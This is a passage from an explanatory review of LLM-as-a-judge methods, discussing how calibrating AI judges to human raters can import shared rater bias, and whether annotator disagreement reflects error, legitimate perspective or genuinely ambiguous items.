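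Calibrating a judge to human scores can give it a rater error it didn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the Brazilian essays 56 points below the human raters, who may have been generous. If they were 50 points too generous, Sonnet 4.5 was only 6 points too harsh. Calibrating it to their scores would make it 50 points too generous.

Ferrara and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences. If we add 1 to every annotator's bias towards long replies and subtract 1 from the reward of every long reply, the predicted choices stay the same. The choices can therefore show that one annotator likes length more than another, but not whether long replies are really better or everyone overvalues them.

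Their method still reduced a shared bias in the experiments because it starts every bias at zero and begins with a chatbot that hasn't yet learned from the votes. Training then attributed most of the shared preference to the bias terms, which kept the chatbot close to its original use of the feature. A chatbot that was too wordy before training would therefore stay too wordy. A developer can instead set a target, such as using woman-coded and man-coded names equally often, but the researchers describe choosing that target as a normative decision that can't be made from the votes.

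Information from outside the panel can reveal an error its raters share. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased. Amorim and colleagues used 50 essays scored by linguists to show that removing suspect training scores had helped. Outside judgements may also contain errors, but they can still expose the panel's errors that they don't share.

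### Error or a legitimate difference of opinion

This section has so far treated departures from the panel's average as errors, but Kennedy and colleagues interpret the same severity estimate as an annotator's perspective on hate speech. In their view, annotators can give different answers as long as each interprets the questions consistently.

The choice between these interpretations affects what a judge learns. Suppose eight of ten annotators rate a set of comments about a minority group 1 out of 5 for harm, while two annotators who belong to that group rate them 4. If the two rate everything 3 points higher than the others, a simple severity adjustment will change all ten ratings to the average, 1.6. Removing the two as outliers would leave only ratings of 1. Either way, the training data would no longer show that a fifth of the annotators saw serious harm.

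Wullschleger and colleagues warn about the same problem in models that estimate annotators' ability. An annotator with a valid minority view will often disagree with the majority, so the model may estimate their ability as low. Low ability is a reasonable explanation for disagreement about which animal is in a photograph, but it is much harder to defend as an explanation for disagreement about whether a joke is offensive.

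Some ratings differ because the question has more than one defensible answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why people's ratings vary: they interpret the task differently, they make slips, or they have to choose one answer when they think several are reasonable.

Suppose ten people all think a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic, but when forced to choose one answer, eight of them pick "toxic". One judge also accepts both answers but returns "not toxic" when it can give only one, so it matches two of the ten people. Another accepts only "toxic" and matches eight. The second judge looks better, even though the first judge's full assessment matches everyone's. Asking people and judges to mark every reasonable answer would reveal this. The published version of the study,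 *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the fuller ratings.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers more evidence that some disagreement comes from the material. It compared language models with one human coder at a time and found that model and coder agreed much less on texts that people disagreed about. The models also disagreed more with each other on those texts. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. But hard texts with one correct answer would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that the competing answers are equally valid.

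There is also good evidence that many differences are plain errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people gave very different scores to near-identical material, which is hard to describe as a perspective. Repeated ratings can identify such inconsistency, but they can't show whether a consistent difference is legitimate, because a harsh examiner may be as consistent as an annotator with a considered view of hate speech.

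Which rater differences count as errors therefore depends on what the scores are for. Examiners are supposed to apply the same standard to every candidate, so a candidate shouldn't lose marks for getting a strict examiner, however sincere that examiner is. An AI judge of offensive language has no comparable standard if it is meant to predict how different people will react. Its developer could keep the groups' ratings separate and report a prediction for each group, and could also use a network like Kennedy's to show how the prediction changes with the annotator's severity.

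Tests of judges involve the same choice. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree substantially about individual items, and that small leaderboards hide this. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a judge can stand in for human annotators, and simulated a larger and a smaller group that each had its own correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but when that group dominated the pool, a judge that represented the smaller group's views rarely did. The paper recommends other versions of the test for developers who want each perspective to count. It also advises against using the test when agreement among annotators is below 0.2, because even a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is very low.
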